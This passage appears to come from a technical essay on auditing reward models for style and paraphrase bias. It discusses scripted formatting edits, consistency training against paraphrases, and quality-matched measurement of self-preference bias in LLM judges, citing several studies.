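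Paraphrasing can especially easily obscure a difference in length between two versions. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, found that the models shortened the texts in most collections by 5% to 37% on average, but lengthened those in one by 40%. *Quantifying the Risks of Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity* (2024) reports that language models changed length much less consistently than dedicated writing assistants. If a paraphraser shortened a 200-word version by 20% and lengthened a 100-word version by 40%, the gap between them would shrink from 100 words to 20. The models in *CLEAR* also changed sentiment, in different directions for German and English texts.

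Paraphrasing first would avoid this problem. The rewriter would paraphrase the original and then add the attribute to the paraphrase, and the auditor would compare these two texts, both in the rewriter's style. No later step could weaken the attribute. The estimate would be t plus the effect of any style the second pass adds, and the second pass added little style in the tests by Tripto and colleagues. Like double rewriting, this takes two rewrites per response, but the second doesn't have to restore anything the first removed. For attributes such as length, it would have the same error as double rewriting.

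### Editing without a language model

A script can remove bold type from a response by deleting the double asterisks that mark it, without changing any words. No rewriter is involved, so there is no style bonus, and the change in score is the effect of removing the bold type from that response. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* measures bold type by counting these asterisks, and measures exclamation marks and paragraph breaks in a similar way.

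Adding bold type is harder, since the script has to choose which words to mark, and a poor choice could justifiably lower the score. Using only responses that already contain bold type avoids this problem, but there may be few of them. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a study of format bias, reports bold type in fewer than 2% of the responses in its data.

A script can't edit sentiment this way. In the earlier example about the basil plant, it could put "a dozen seedlings" in bold, but no simple rule would turn "most of them die" into a hopeful sentence that still fits the rest of the answer. Changing complexity or helpfulness also requires new wording. A script can shorten an answer by deleting sentences, but it can't write useful new ones to lengthen it.

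Scripted edits can still reveal large biases. Wu and colleagues noticed that in the maths problems of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the correct solution always had its final answer in a box and the incorrect one always had it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. A rewriter's phrasing can't explain this drop, because the swap was scripted.

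An exact edit can have side effects too. Wu and colleagues also put ten quotation marks on each side of a response. This keeps the meaning but arguably makes the style worse, so a lower score might be fair. They therefore made the same edit to both responses in a pair and checked whether the reward model's ranking changed.

*BiasReducer* avoids using a rewriter by building its test set from existing human votes, selecting pairs in which style and human preference conflict. Because the two responses in a pair also differ in content, the test can show that a reward model follows style when people don't, but not how much a particular feature changes the score.

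Auditors could also use scripted edits to check a rewriter. Suppose deleting bold type with a script lowers the score by 0.10, but asking a rewriter to delete it raises the score by 0.15. The rewriter's other changes must have added 0.25 points. This figure would apply only to similarly small edits.

### Training the reward model to ignore paraphrasing

Wu and colleagues tried to fix the reward model instead of the text. They started with a Llama 3 model and a dataset of responses that people had rated. Llama 3 70B paraphrased each response y to produce a second version ỹ, and training minimised the average of

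(R(x, y) − rating)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

The first term penalises scores that differ from the human rating, and the second penalises any gap between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The researchers set α to 10, so a gap of 0.3 points adds 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 to the penalty.

They then tested the reward model on RewardBench pairs altered in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typos and irrelevant phrases. The table compares it with a reward model trained without the second term. The last two columns show how many percentage points accuracy fell after the alterations.

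| Type of prompt | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Drop, all alterations | Drop, paraphrases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 15.3 → 7.9 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 16.6 → 8.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 9.2 → 5.8 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 20.7 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

On difficult chat prompts, the new training roughly halved the overall drop in accuracy but hardly changed the drop caused by paraphrases. On ordinary chat and safety prompts, paraphrases lowered accuracy much less than before. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell in all four groups. In a separate test, though, a Llama judge preferred responses chosen with the new reward model over those chosen with the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons.

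These results don't show how far the training reduced the rewriter effect. The test used paraphrases of both responses in each pair, so a reward model could give every paraphrase an extra 0.3 points without losing accuracy. The same Llama model also wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, and it belongs to the same family as the reward model. A reward model that learns to ignore Llama's phrasing may still be influenced by GPT-4o's.

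This kind of training is useful to developers, but an auditor has to measure the reward model as it stands. If a company has already trained a chatbot with the old reward model, auditing a corrected version won't show which habits the chatbot was rewarded for. Editing a finished reward model's internal representation has the same problem, and Fein and colleagues class style as resistant to simple edits of that kind. An auditor can still use the comparison in the second term, because the average of R(x, ỹ) − R(x, y) is the placebo effect described in the previous section and can be measured without retraining.

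### Matching rewrites by quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, reduced self-preference by changing the judge's instructions. The judge chose the better response separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those choices replaced its overall verdict. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased judges, but it fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and by an average of less than 20% for the other three. This method can't be used with a reward model that produces a single score, because such a model doesn't follow instructions about how to judge.

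The way Yang and colleagues measured the bias is more useful. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 2,000 responses from 20 models, and the researchers kept pairs whose average ratings were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. They then calculated

bias = rate of choosing its own response − baseline rate

A choice counted only if the judge made it in both orders. The baseline came from pairs of responses by two other models, with one response in each pair designated as the target. LongCat chose its own response 74.1% of the time and the target 43.4% of the time, a bias of 30.7 percentage points.

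Yang and colleagues' baseline can't remove general preferences about style, though they intended it to. It includes each pair twice, with each response as the target once. A judge that chooses consistently picks the target in exactly one of the two cases, whatever style it favors, so the baseline is half the rate of consistent choices. A reward model's scores don't depend on the order of the responses, so its baseline would always be 50%, apart from ties.

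Matching by quality could still work in an audit. Two rewriters, one related to the reward model and one not, would make the same edit to each response, and the auditor would keep only the pairs that independent graders rated equally good. If a Llama-based reward model then preferred the Llama rewriter's versions more often than a Qwen-based one did, quality would be a less likely explanation. The preference could go either way, since nine of the 20 judges chose their own responses less often than the baseline.

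Responses would need to be matched on quality more precisely than in this study. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points when they rated the same response, more than twice the gap that Yang and colleagues allowed between "equal" responses, so some of the pairs they treated as equal probably differed in quality. More graders would make the average ratings more reliable, but the graders could still all rate polished text higher.
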